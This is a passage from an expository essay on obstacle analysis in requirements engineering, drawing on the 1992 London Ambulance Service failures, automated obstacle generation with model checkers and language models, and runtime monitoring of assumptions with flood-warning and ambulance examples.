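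They stopped refining some branches of the obstacle tree almost at once. For accurate location information, the obstacle is just that the tracking system reports a location inaccurately, because they didn't know enough about the device to go further. They argue that this doesn't matter, because an engineer can choose a remedy without knowing why the device fails. That is true of remedies that tolerate inaccurate locations. But the inquiry team found that an error in a formula from the tracking supplier had caused the system to miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Somebody who knew this could have removed that cause altogether, though not others such as radio blackspots.

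### How well the list matched the failures

Van Lamsweerde and Letier report that their obstacles covered the problems that occurred in the two failures, as well as many that could have occurred but did not. Their tables for two goals, mobilising an ambulance and knowing that it has left, contain 35 main entries, with one obstacle listed twice. Eight of these entries match an event from 1992.

The other 27 could be useful foresight or clutter, and the analysis includes no likelihood estimates to help tell which. At least one was realistic. No event from October or November matches the entry for an order that the station printer fails to print, but earlier that year the service had failed to send an ambulance because somebody had turned off a printer and the incident was lost from the printer's memory.

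Some of the matches counted as "covered" are also loose. The entry "order not sent" covers the crash of 4 November only in the sense that a frozen server sends no orders. An engineer who read that entry would not have known to look for a memory leak or to test the standby server.

The tree also lists causes separately, but the causes of the October failure reinforced each other. The inquiry team found that many of the imperfections might not have been serious individually. Missed button presses led to bad allocations, which frustrated crews, who then missed more button presses. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that combinations of obstacles made the failures worse, and advise engineers to favour remedies that address such combinations. But their derivation rules don't identify which combinations will escalate.

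### Ways to resolve an obstacle

One obstacle illustrates the choice of remedies particularly well. A crew at a station reads a printed order and sets off in a different vehicle from the one allocated. The patient may not be harmed, but the software now records the vehicle still in the garage as taken and the one on the road as free, and it uses those records for its next allocations.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier write that resolving this obstacle inappropriately caused many of the reported failures. The inquiry team, however, listed 11 reasons why the software might lack correct information about a vehicle, and crews switching vehicles is part of one of them. Managers had thought the computer would end the stations' practice of choosing which ambulance to send, a belief that the inquiry team called "misguided or naive". Crews continued to switch vehicles, and staff had to clear the resulting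 exception messages by hand.

The most direct alternative is **prevention**, which adds the goal that the obstacle never occurs. No ambulance may leave without its own order, and a person at the station or an automatic lock enforces this. The same rule would help prevent duplicate mobilisations. But a new goal has its own obstacles. If a vehicle's terminal is in a radio blackspot and never receives the order, the lock would keep the right ambulance in the garage.

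An engineer can also change the environment, for example by leaving the incident's location off the printed order and showing it only on the terminal in the allocated ambulance. A crew in another vehicle then won't know where to go. Van Lamsweerde and Letier consider this change quite risky if terminals are likely to break down.

With **substitution**, the service drops the problematic goal and reaches the higher goal another way. The order goes to a station without naming a vehicle, and the crews choose which to send, which also transfers a decision from the software to people. Staff did something similar between 27 October and 4 November, when they contacted the nearest station and let it choose the vehicle. The inquiry team judged that this worked reasonably well, but the service had also added call takers and was using voice radio to clear up misunderstandings, so the effect of the substitution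 alone is unknown.

**Reduction** makes the obstacle rarer without ruling it out. Here, the service could reward crews who take the allocated vehicle or penalise those who don't. For crews getting lost, one of the causes in the previous section's tree, van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest going back to allocating ambulances within divisions, as the service's later design did.

The remaining strategies accept that the obstacle will sometimes occur. **Mitigation** limits the damage. For example, the crew could tell the radio operator which vehicle it has taken, and the operator could correct the record. On 26 October this would have run into another obstacle, because staff had been told to keep voice communication to a minimum. The inquiry team found that wrong and duplicate allocations went uncorrected as a result.

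**Goal restoration** re-establishes a goal after it has failed. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's example is a crew that ignores an order on its terminal. The terminal could sound an alarm, or the system could detect that nobody has responded and allocate another ambulance. But if crews have switched vehicles, the allocated ambulance may not respond because another has already gone, and the system may send a second one to the same patient. The 1992 software did something similar when it put incidents that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list because it had not received the expected button presses.

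Finally, the engineer can **weaken the goal**. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the ideal goal that every mobilised ambulance eventually intervenes, which a breakdown would make false. Their weaker version is:

Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ (¬Breakdown(a) W Intervention(a, inc)) ⇒ ◇Intervention(a, inc)

The weakened goal requires an intervention only if the ambulance doesn't break down first. Patients whose ambulance broke down would be left waiting, so the engineer also has to strengthen a neighbouring goal to require that, for every reported incident, the service eventually mobilises an ambulance that doesn't break down on the way. In practice, somebody has to send a replacement. The same approach would work for switched vehicles, although the paper doesn't apply it there. "The allocated ambulance leaves" could become "a suitable ambulance leaves", since the 3-minute goal never required a particular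 vehicle. The neighbouring goal would then require that the software be told which ambulance left.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave the choice between these strategies to an assessment of risk and cost, and they don't say exactly where a remedy belongs in the goal tree. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde noted that engineers still had no guidance on this in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (2014), and set two conditions for a valid remedy. The obstacle must not defeat the remedy, and the remedy must help satisfy a goal higher in the tree, or a weakened form of that goal. A crew's report to the radio operator meets the first condition, because switching vehicles doesn't stop the crew from calling. But that condition covers only the obstacle being resolved, so the engineer would find the problem of restricted radio use only by analysing the remedy for obstacles too.

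### How strong the evidence is

The ambulance analysis can't show that the method would have predicted the failures, because Van Lamsweerde and Letier, who invented the method, built their goal tree from the inquiry report. They already knew that crews had switched vehicles when they derived this as a possible obstacle. A fairer test would give analysts only documents from before 26 October 1992 and measure how many of the later problems they listed, how many irrelevant ones they added and how long it took. The published analysis contains no record of hours or false alarms. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also thank Alessandra Russo for finding an error in one of the ambulance derivations, which they did by hand.

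The service also had warning of some obstacles before the launch, so it probably didn't need a longer list of them. Crews had switched vehicles during partial trials earlier in 1992, and the software had coped badly. In March, the service's systems manager recommended load tests of the communications network, but the inquiry team found no evidence that project managers acted on this. A memo from December 1991 had scheduled a full review of radio capacity for after the launch. Obstacle analysis might have made these problems harder to overlook by tying each one to a goal, but managers could still have gone ahead with the launch.

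Later users of obstacle analysis have reported benefits without measuring them against an alternative. In *Using obstacle analysis to identify contingency requirements on an unpiloted aerial vehicle*, Lutz, Patterson-Hine and colleagues (2006) applied a simplified, informal version to two subsystems of a NASA project that flew small autonomous helicopters. They identified obstacles, such as a lens cap left on a camera, mainly with two established safety techniques, failure mode tables and fault trees. Obstacle analysis helped them most in working out remedies and what these required. For example, when images exceeded the available memory, the software could keep the ones most likely to show the target, but only if it knew the helicopter's position, and the camera software had no access to the GPS data. Most of the new requirements concerned gaps like this, where software lacked information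 or control that a remedy needed. The researchers had no comparison group and did not log their hours. Their study supports using obstacle analysis alongside other techniques, but can't show that it finds more obstacles than those techniques do.

The industrial evidence is broader but less detailed. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) reports that a spin-off company from the inventors' university had used KAOS in about 20 projects, in fields from steel production to hospital emergency services. According to van Lamsweerde, anticipating what could go wrong helped to discover missing requirements in many of these projects, but the paper does not say how many obstacles were found. *Systematic elaboration of scalability requirements through goal-obstacle analysis* (Duboc, Letier and Rosenblum, 2013) applied the approach to a large financial fraud detection system to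 find how growth in its workload could defeat its goals. This was also a case study, and Letier is one of the method's inventors.

*A controlled experiment to evaluate the understandability of KAOS and i* compared two groups of bachelor's students, who answered questions about models of robotic systems written in KAOS and in a rival notation, i-star. They understood the i-star models better. None of these studies compared how many obstacles analysts found with and without the method.

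Van Lamsweerde reports that a medium-sized KAOS project took 3 to 8 person-months, of which 33% went on building models, 27% on transcripts, summaries and other source material, and 16% on interviews. These figures cover all of requirements engineering and do not list obstacle analysis separately. This effort may be reasonable for a dispatch system that will run for years, but a language-model agent writes a plan in seconds, so a program would have to do most of the analysis.

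## Generating obstacles automatically, by model checking and by language models

Deriving obstacles by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss a step. *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (Alrajeh, Kramer, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2012) presents a program that automates most of the derivation. The program searches for sequences of events in which the goal fails and then works out which condition made it fail, rather than imitating the regression that an engineer does on paper. Language models have since made it much easier to get a list of obstacles, because an engineer can describe the system in English and ask for one.

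### Model checking and inductive learning

A model checker is a program that tests a property against every possible run of a system. The engineer gives it a property written in temporal logic and a model of the system, which consists of states and the events that lead from one to another. If some run violates the property, the checker prints that run, called a counterexample. If no run does, the property holds throughout the model, which ordinary testing can't establish because tests cover only some runs. But the model may still describe the real system inaccurately.

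A counterexample is a single sequence of events, such as "the signal changed to stop and then the driver ignored it", while an obstacle is a general condition, such as "at some time the signal shows stop and the driver is unresponsive". Alrajeh and colleagues generalized from counterexamples to obstacles using inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The learner receives background knowledge, positive examples that the rule must cover, negative examples that it must exclude, and limits on the form of the rule. It outputs a short, human-readable formula. One example of each kind can be enough, because the background knowledge rules out most candidate rules.

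### The loop, with a train and a signal

The engineer supplies a goal, some domain properties, and a list of the events that make each condition true or false. In the paper's small example, the goal is that a train stops when the signal is set to stop:

StopSignal ⇒ ○ TrainStopped

The operator ○ means "at the next point in time". There are two domain properties, given here as van Lamsweerde writes them in the lecture slides:

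TrainStopped ⇒ DriverResponsive

TrainStopped ⇒ SignalVisible

These are necessary conditions, like D1 to D3 in the runway example. If a train stopped at a signal, the driver must have been responsive and the signal visible. The program then repeats five steps.

1. It builds a model containing every run that the domain properties allow.
2. The checker looks for a run that violates the goal.
3. The checker looks for a run that satisfies the goal. Any run without a violation would technically do, including one in which the signal never shows stop, but the learner could get nothing from that. The checker therefore tests the opposite claim, StopSignal ⇒ ○ ¬TrainStopped. A counterexample to this claim is a run in which the signal shows stop and the train does stop.
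4. The learner looks for a condition that is present in the violating run and absent from the satisfying one. The violating run is the positive example here, because the learner is trying to describe failure.
5. The engineer chooses the likely and severe obstacles from the learner's candidates. The program adds their negations to the background knowledge, so the next model contains no run in which they occur.

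In the fourth step, the learner starts from the rule that the train stops after a stop signal unless something obstructs it. This is the same kind of rule as McCarthy's, that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. In the violating run the train did not stop, so something must have obstructed it, and the learner searches for what that was. The example takes two rounds:

| Round | Run that violates the goal | Run that satisfies it | Obstacle learned |
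|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal set to stop, driver ignores it | Signal set to stop, train stops | ◇(StopSignal ∧ ○ ¬DriverResponsive) |
| 2 | Signal set to stop, view of it becomes obstructed | Signal set to stop, train stops | ◇(StopSignal ∧ ○ ¬SignalVisible) |

If the engineer then adds facts about what makes a driver unresponsive, the loop continues and produces more specific obstacles.

### When the loop stops

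The loop ends when the checker can't find another run that violates the goal. The obstacles found by then are domain-complete. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the method can always reach a domain-complete set if the goal is consistent with the domain properties, and they report that the train example does so after the second round.

The two domain properties above are not enough for this, because they give only necessary conditions for the train to stop. They allow a run in which the driver is responsive and the signal is visible but the brakes fail, and the checker should find that run in round three. The loop can end after two rounds only if the model also includes the property that a responsive driver who can see the signal stops the train, which is the counterpart to D4 in the runway example. Van Lamsweerde's slides list failed brakes as a third obstacle and put three question marks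 after the statement that the train will stop if none of the three obstacles occurs.

As with regression by hand, an engineer must supply the facts about the domain. The program helps with this, because a run that looks absurd to an engineer usually means a fact is missing. In one of the paper's larger tests, the checker produced a run in which an incident was resolved before any ambulance had set off. This showed that a domain property was too weak.

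### Results on the ambulance system

That larger test was the London Ambulance Service. One goal was that a mobilised ambulance arrives within 11 minutes. The engineers' domain properties required the ambulance to stay mobilised and in service until it arrived. The checker found a run in which an ambulance sets off, goes off call and loses its mobilisation, and nobody reaches the patient. The learner used this run and a successful one to produce several obstacles, including the ambulance going out of service, the ambulance service retracting the mobilisation, and the ambulance service cancelling the ambulance's allocation to the incident. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's patterns had not produced the cancelled allocation, which Alrajeh and colleagues relate to the incorrect allocations described in the inquiry report.

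They report that the program generated all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, and some others. They don't say how many, and they give no running times. They write that their applications to medium-sized case studies indicate that the method scales. The computation needed to translate a formula grows exponentially with its length, but they expect individual goals and domain properties to stay short. Whether the loop takes seconds or hours matters for using it on agents' plans, because an agent could not wait overnight for a result as a dispatch system's engineers could.

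The test was also easier than it may appear, because the formal model of the ambulance service came from earlier work by van Lamsweerde and Letier and already contained many of the necessary conditions that lead to the known obstacles. The test showed that the program could recover and extend an expert analysis when given an expert's model. The program's performance on a model written by somebody new to ambulance dispatch is unknown.

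A person also has to check the results. For the goal that an ambulance's intervention resolves the incident, the learner proposed an obstacle labeled "critical care not given to patient", but its formula describes an injured patient who never critically needs a certain resource. That would not stop anyone from resolving the incident. Other candidates were too general; for example, the learner sometimes treated an unresponsive driver as an obstacle even when the signal was not set to stop. Giving the learner more runs that satisfied the goal helped.

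The example runs can come from successful and failed executions instead of a model checker. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) makes this point while applying obstacle analysis to failures of machine-learning systems such as automated braking for pedestrians. Using executions would suit agents, which produce plenty of logs. But logs contain only failures that have already happened, whereas a checker also finds those that could happen, so using logs would lose the guarantee of completeness.

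### Revising the goals

*Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) also automates part of the next step, changing the design once an obstacle is known. Its program handles two of the strategies from the ambulance analysis, substituting a goal or weakening it. The program takes a goal tree, some runs in which the obstacle occurs and some in which it does not, and searches for the smallest set of edits that makes every goal hold in all of these runs. When it edits one goal, it also edits the parents and neighbours as needed, so that meeting the subgoals still meets the goal above them.

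The first example is the car whose handbrake could release because the air conditioning, not the driver, had sped up the motor. In its first pass, the program replaced the accelerator with a manual brake button in six goals, and in its second it replaced the motor's speed with the state of a handbrake controller. In the revised design, the driver switches the button off and the controller releases the brake. This is a sensible solution, but the engineers had already added the button and the controller to the domain description, so the program only worked out where they belonged in the tree.

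The program also produced a remedy similar to the one suggested above for crews who switch vehicles. In the run it received, the service sends an order to one ambulance, withdraws the order and mobilises another ambulance. The original goal required the ambulance named in the order to set off. The program revised it to require only that some ambulance sets off for the incident, and carried this change through to seven other goals.

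These revisions come with guarantees, but mostly for the runs supplied. The paper's treatment of breakdowns shows why this matters. In the run used there, an ambulance breaks down at the same moment as it is mobilised. One of the three revised goals that the program proposed, and the one that Alrajeh and colleagues prefer, is:

Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ ¬BrokenDown(a) ⇒ ◇≤3 Intervention(a, inc)

The revised goal holds in that run because the ambulance is never both mobilised and working. If the ambulance instead breaks down one time unit after it sets off, it has briefly been both, so the revised goal still requires it to arrive, and the breakdown still makes the goal fail. Another round with such a run would expose this gap, but the first round does not.

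### Computing what a design needs from its environment

Researchers in controller synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from specifications, have a converse technique. It holds the design fixed and computes how the environment must behave for the design to succeed. For a goal that must always hold, the calculation starts by letting the environment do anything. The program marks every state in which the goal has failed, then every state from which the design's own next steps would lead to failure. The resulting assumption is that the environment never makes a move into a marked state.

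Jackson's lift is a simple numerical example. The controller switches the motor off when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Suppose the hotel accepts a stop within a quarter of an inch of the floor. The design then works only if the car travels between 8 and 8.5 inches after the motor stops. An engineer can calculate this range without having thought of worn winding gear. The normal distance, 8 inches, is at the very edge of the range. Engineers can also compare designs this way, since a design that works in a wider range of environments is more robust.

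The computed assumption can also be useless. If the model of the zoo turnstile doesn't limit what visitors can do, the assumption is that nobody enters when entries already equal payments, which only repeats the owner's goal. To get an assumption worth monitoring, the engineer has to describe how visitors and barriers behave, which is the same knowledge that obstacle analysis needs.

### Language models as generators

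A language model can list hazards without such a description. The 2025 and 2026 studies that compared language models' output with experts' mostly examined goal models, hazards and requirements, not obstacles in van Lamsweerde and Letier's sense. Their results are still relevant to obstacles because the tasks are similar.

Goal models come first in the method, so errors there would affect everything after them. In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o extract goals from interviews in which graduate students asked other students how they used various web applications. GPT-4o found 173 of the 249 goals that the interviewers had listed themselves (69%), and added 30 that they had overlooked. Sharfuddin and Breaux report the match as 62.0%, which is 173 out of all 279 goals.

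Nearly all of GPT-4o's goals had a basis in the transcripts. In one of the two exceptions, a speaker had mentioned an obstacle, being unable to save and read posts while offline, and the model listed saving and reading posts offline as a goal. GPT-4o did less well at arranging goals into a tree. Of 300 sampled links between a goal and a subgoal, 227 were correct, so an obstacle analyst working from such a tree would find that about a quarter of the links were wrong. Judging these links isn't easy for people either. The two researchers' agreement was only fair when they first judged links independently, and it became substantial after they wrote rules for the difficult cases.

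**Recall and precision.** Several groups have looked for hazards using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which an analyst goes through every command that a controller can give and asks how it could cause harm, for example by being missing, wrong, mistimed or stopped too early. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through such a checklist, though this is the researchers' impression and not a measurement. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports measurements. When the researchers queried a model repeatedly, recall (the share of the correct items that the model found) levelled off at around 92%, while precision (the share of the model's items that were correct) fell steadily. Separate queries to check each item removed some of the false ones. The task was to find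 what a single document implied, so the 92% does not cover hazards that the document's writers had failed to consider.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a program creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and type of error, so the language model doesn't have to produce the whole checklist itself. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, this produced between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. Every combination of the listed controllers and commands gets a slot, which resembles domain-completeness. But the language model also writes that list, and if it omits a controller, the analysis misses all of that controller's hazards. Comparing two such analyses is also difficult. The share of items found in common was 43 to 61 percentage points lower when they were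 matched by shared words than when they were matched by meaning.

**Missing context.** The largest of these comparisons is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in real car projects, in which a car produced drive force when it shouldn't have. *SAFARI* tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 test cases. Given the driving situation, each model had to describe the hazardous event and then rate the risk. The models identified the people in danger almost perfectly, but they were much worse at reproducing the chain of events in the experts' descriptions. The best score on that was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by another language model whose scores agreed well with engineers' ratings.

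The typical error was to leave out context. In one case, the expert described a car that accelerates on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. The summary of the situation printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have had no way of knowing about it. But the summary does give the distance, which the model left out, and the model added the word "straight" itself. Such details can decide whether a remedy for an obstacle works, since a driver with 33 metres to spare may have time to brake.

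The models rated risk poorly. The best one scored 0.261 at assigning the standard safety levels, on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. A few simple rules written by the researchers scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models also made the dangerous error of rating cases that needed a safety level as needing none. They did this in 14.9% of such cases without step-by-step reasoning and in 41.0% when asked to reason step by step. An engineer who uses a language model to list obstacles should therefore not also rely on it to decide which ones to ignore. *SAFARI* tests only how models describe and rate a malfunction they are given, so it does not show how many malfunctions they would identify on their own.

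*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude with documents that a team of experts had written for an imaginary unmanned military vehicle. With the right prompts, an automatic similarity measure could barely distinguish the models' text from the experts'. Similarity scores had risen sharply when the researchers told the models how long each answer should be, which suggests that the measure captured style more than content.

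The researchers then read the text that had scored highest. When asked for the vehicle's environmental attributes, Claude had written that the vehicle must operate from −20 to +60 degrees Celsius, in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather". It cited no standard or analysis for the temperatures. The experts had interpreted the question differently and required the vehicle to comply with environmental law. Claude also gave a target price of $383 million per vehicle, compared with the experts' $0.6 million, and a total cost of ownership of $25 million, less than the price of a single vehicle. Topcu and colleagues note that they used one set of expert documents and that newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the size of the errors may be out of date.

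The temperature range is a greater concern than the price because it looks like a good environmental assumption, while nobody would believe the price. A program could monitor from the first day whether the temperature stays between −20 and +60 degrees. But if nobody derived those limits from the vehicle's parts, the vehicle might fail at 45 degrees without the monitor reporting a problem.

### Joining the two methods

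Model checking and learning give an engineer obstacles that follow from a stated model, and a proof when the list is complete relative to that model, but someone must first write the model in temporal logic. A language model can start from a paragraph of English. Its training text covers failed brakes, fog and air conditioning, so it may well suggest conditions the engineer had not thought to write down, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is a real obstacle or that the list is complete. It would make sense to have the language model propose facts and the formal tools work out their consequences.

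Researchers have done this for related problems. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes language models proposing invariants, conditions that hold in every state a circuit can reach, and a formal tool checking each proposal. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a study by Wu and Lee in which GPT-4 wrote formal properties for a model of a system without seeing the full requirements. Wu and Lee recommend that developers list properties themselves first, then use the language model to find ones they missed. A short paper from March 2026, *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models*, comes closest to obstacle analysis. It proposes, as future work, that a language model suggest properties that may reveal unstated assumptions and translate them into temporal logic for a model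 checker. Nobody appears to have published the full loop of Alrajeh and colleagues with a language model supplying the domain properties.

A formal tool can't check a claim about drivers or brakes the way it checks an invariant of a circuit, because it has the whole circuit to check against but no complete description of drivers or brakes. A language model's false claims would therefore go into the formal model along with the true ones, and some would do much more harm than others.

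If the language model proposes the false necessary condition that trains can stop only in daylight, the loop would produce the obstacle "the signal shows stop at night", which an engineer would quickly delete. If the model instead wrongly proposes that a responsive driver who can see the signal always stops the train, the program would, as with a false D4, report its list of obstacles as complete although it omits failed brakes. An engineer could let a language model propose necessary conditions freely, but should have somebody who knows the domain confirm every claim that a set of conditions is sufficient. When an agent writes a plan and carries it out within a minute, there is usually nobody to do this. The agent could still use the necessary conditions as a checklist, but it would have no good grounds for treating the list as complete.

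## Monitoring assumptions in a running system: ambulance dispatch and flood warning

Engineers list obstacles before a system runs and guess how often each one will occur, and those guesses determine which obstacles get a remedy. *Software Requirements Engineering* (Cailliau, 2018) shows how unreliable the guesses can be. Cailliau, a volunteer emergency medical technician in Brussels, asked five experienced technicians about obstacles in the city's ambulance dispatch system. One thought crews had the data terminal in their vehicle switched off in 67% of cases, and the other four said 0% or 1%. The figure was 33%, according to statistics. All five said crews took an order meant for another ambulance in 0% of cases, although London crews did this in 1992.

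A running system can count such events instead. In 2017, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, proposed that engineers prepare several remedies, which they call countermeasures, and let the system choose among them according to what it observes. They extended the work in a 2019 journal article with the same title. Their method follows a cycle that is common in software that adapts itself:

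1. **Monitor.** The system observes how often each obstacle occurs.
2. **Analyse.** It calculates from this how often its goals are met, and compares the result with the rate that the engineers require.
3. **Plan.** If the rate is too low, it looks for a better set of countermeasures.
4. **Execute.** It switches to them.

### A monitor with three verdicts

Many obstacles last for some time, so a monitor often can't judge them at once. In Cailliau's flood-warning example, a radar measures the depth of a river, and its readings become inaccurate in dusty air. The obstacle occurs if the air is dusty now and stays dusty for the next two seconds:

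◇(□≤2 s DustyEnvironment)

The monitor tests the part inside the brackets, starting from a given second. It uses LTL3, a three-valued temporal logic that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart developed. The verdict is "true" if the formula will hold whatever happens next, "false" if it will fail whatever happens next, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

To build the monitor, a program translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each new observation leads from one state to the next. For every state, the program checks whether any future observations could still satisfy the formula. It then does the same for the formula's negation and combines the two automata. The verdict in a combined state is "true" if only the formula can still be satisfied, "false" if only the negation can, and "inconclusive" if both can. The monitor therefore gives its verdict as early as possible. For example,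 it returns "false" after one second of clean air, without waiting for the two seconds to pass.

Building the automaton can be slow, because the work can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The engineers do it once, before launch. The running system then starts a new copy of the monitor at every observation, since the obstacle could begin at any moment, but each copy is only a pointer to a state in the shared automaton. In Cailliau's example, the first four observations go like this:

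| | Second 0 | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Dusty | Dusty | Dusty | Clean |
| Copy started at 0 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | True | |
| Copy started at 1 | | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | False |
| Copy started at 2 | | | Inconclusive | False |
| Copy started at 3 | | | | False |

"Inconclusive" here means that later observations could still settle the verdict. The logic assumes that the observations are accurate and up to date. If the dust sensor stops working and the software keeps reading its last value, the monitor will keep giving verdicts as if that value were current. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends that a monitor of assumptions report a condition as unknown when the evidence is missing, stale, ambiguous or unauthenticated. It adds that finding no violation doesn't prove an assumption holds unless somebody has shown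 that the monitor would have caught every violation.

### From verdicts to rates

The system estimates how often an obstacle occurs by dividing the number of "true" verdicts by the total number of "true" and "false" verdicts. It leaves out copies that are still inconclusive. In the table, one copy out of four ended in "true", which would give a rate of 25%.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde use a stricter definition. They calculate a separate rate for each system state in which a copy started, and take the highest. The dusty states at seconds 0 and 1 differ in some other observed condition, so they count as different states. The only copy that started in the first of them ended in "true", so the reported rate after four observations is 100%. This caution makes sense for a safety goal, because an average could hide a situation in which the obstacle nearly always occurs. But a single event in a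 rare state can raise the rate to 100%.

The system should therefore collect enough observations before it reacts. Cailliau calculates that if an obstacle's true rate is about 20%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 6,146 observations. At one observation per second, that requires an hour and 42 minutes in the relevant state. The real number is probably higher, because the formula treats observations as independent, whereas two copies of the monitor that start a second apart observe almost the same air.

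Long records, however, would make the system slow to detect a change in the environment, because after 1,000 observations, ten new ones barely change the rate. Cailliau suggests keeping only recent verdicts, for example the last 100. But by the same formula, 100 verdicts give a margin of about eight percentage points either way, so the engineers have to choose between detecting a change quickly and measuring the rate accurately.

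### From obstacles to goals

An obstacle's rate matters only through its effect on goals. Suppose that an office has agents email reports to clients, and wants clients to read them within two days in at least 95% of cases. The office knows of two obstacles. It estimates that the address is out of date in 2% of cases and that a spam filter catches the message in 1%. If the obstacles are independent, a report escapes both with probability

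0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970

so the goal holds in 97.0% of cases. The office then counts for some months and finds that 6% of the addresses are out of date. The calculation becomes

0.94 × 0.99 = 0.931

The goal now holds in only 93.1% of cases, which is below the required 95%, and the system looks for another countermeasure.

In a larger model, the program lists every combination of lowest-level obstacles that would defeat the goal. A combination can be a single obstacle or several that must occur together, such as the failure of an email and of a backup text message. The program makes this list before launch and stores it as a decision diagram, so at runtime it only has to insert the latest rates.

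Obstacles that are individually infrequent can together make a goal fail often. Cailliau estimated the rates of 34 obstacles in the Brussels system from his own experience, and calculated that the goal of resolving an incident would hold in 6.2% of cases, compared with a required 95%. The model did not yet include countermeasures, so the 6.2% is the share of incidents in which everything goes according to the ideal plan, not the share of patients who received help. Cailliau found that this figure agreed with what happens in practice. Seventeen of the obstacles were each frequent enough to push the goal below 95% on their own.

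The multiplication is valid only if the obstacles are independent, and Cailliau writes that experts must check this carefully. In his model of a cooling system for spent nuclear fuel, a valve and a pump are separate devices, but both stop if the power fails. The calculation is correct only if the engineers have listed the power failure as an obstacle, so that the decision diagram counts it correctly.

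The error from assuming that failures are independent depends on how they combine. In the email example, either obstacle alone defeats the goal. The goal holds in 93.0% of cases if the two obstacles never coincide, and in 94.0% if the spam filter only catches messages to outdated addresses. Both are close to the 93.1% calculated by assuming independence. For backups, the error can be large. If an email and a text message each fail in 5% of cases independently, both fail in 0.25%. If they always fail together, for example because both use the same outdated contact record, both fail in 5%, which is 20 times as often.

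### Choosing another countermeasure

The system finds the lowest total cost of countermeasures at which the goal reaches its required rate, then picks the set at that cost that gives the goal the highest rate. Suppose the office has prepared two countermeasures for outdated addresses. The agent can search recent correspondence for a newer address, which would reduce the obstacle to 3%, or an employee can phone the client, which would reduce it to 1%. The goal would hold in 96.0% of cases with the search and in 98.0% with the phone call. Both are above the required 95%, so the system chooses the search because it costs less.

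Adding countermeasures doesn't always help, because they affect one another. In a version of the flood-warning example, the goal of warning local people holds in 52% of cases without countermeasures, and the engineers require 80%. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde list three sets that each cost 2 units and raise this figure to 68%, 72% and 81%. A larger set that costs 4 units reaches only 77%. The simplest way to choose a set is to try every combination, but each additional countermeasure doubles the number of combinations.

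Engineers attach a short program to each countermeasure, and the system runs it to make the switch. Cailliau simulated this for the flood-warning system, which can measure the river's speed with ultrasound or with a camera. At 8:26, failures of the ultrasound sensor pushed the warning goal below its required rate, and the system changed to the camera. At 8:47, the calculated rate dipped for two seconds because of a statistical fluctuation, but the system did not switch because it compared the rates only every five minutes. At 9:21, noisy images pushed the goal below its required rate again, and the system changed back to ultrasound.

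If no set of countermeasures reaches the required rate, the system uses the best one it has and can ask a person to suggest others. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) presents a different method, for controllers that a program builds from a specification, which is a list of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. If the environment breaks an assumption, such a controller can lose most of its guarantees without warning. The method then weakens the specification step by step until it fits the environment's observed behaviour and a controller can satisfy it again, while trying to save as many guarantees as possible.

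### The simulated ambulance service

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested their method on a simulation of the Brussels ambulance service. Their goal model, adapted from the London analysis, had 44 goals and 158 lowest-level obstacles. The simulation had 15 ambulances and 10 incidents at a time, and the ambulances reached 100 incidents in four hours. The real service had about 25 ambulances and 250 incidents a day.

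Their program built the 158 monitors in about ten seconds on a laptop. While the simulation ran, the program evaluated 351 conditions every second, updated the monitors and recalculated the rates of two high-level goals. Every five minutes, it compared these rates with the required ones. Choosing new countermeasures took about two minutes. Because the simulation ran at ten times normal speed, this was about 20 minutes of simulated time, long enough for several emergencies to go badly.

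They ran three scenarios:

- **Rush hour.** More ambulances got stuck in traffic. The system began to send a different ambulance when this happened, and it also relaxed a goal to allow more time between the scene and the hospital.
- **Sending ambulances that are already on the road.** By day, crews preferred to return to their station between incidents, so the required rate for avoiding such orders rose from 50% to 80%. The system changed to allocation software that favours ambulances at their stations.
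- **Forgotten buttons.** Late at night, crews more often forgot to report their status. The system began to detect it automatically.

In each scenario, the goal's rate rose back above the required level. But part of the improvement during rush hour came from weakening the goal, which didn't get any patient to hospital sooner. The researchers had also written the simulator, the obstacles and the countermeasures, and they introduced only problems the system had been prepared for. They did not rerun the scenarios with fixed countermeasures for comparison. The test shows that the monitoring is fast enough and that the switching works, but not how much a real ambulance service would gain.

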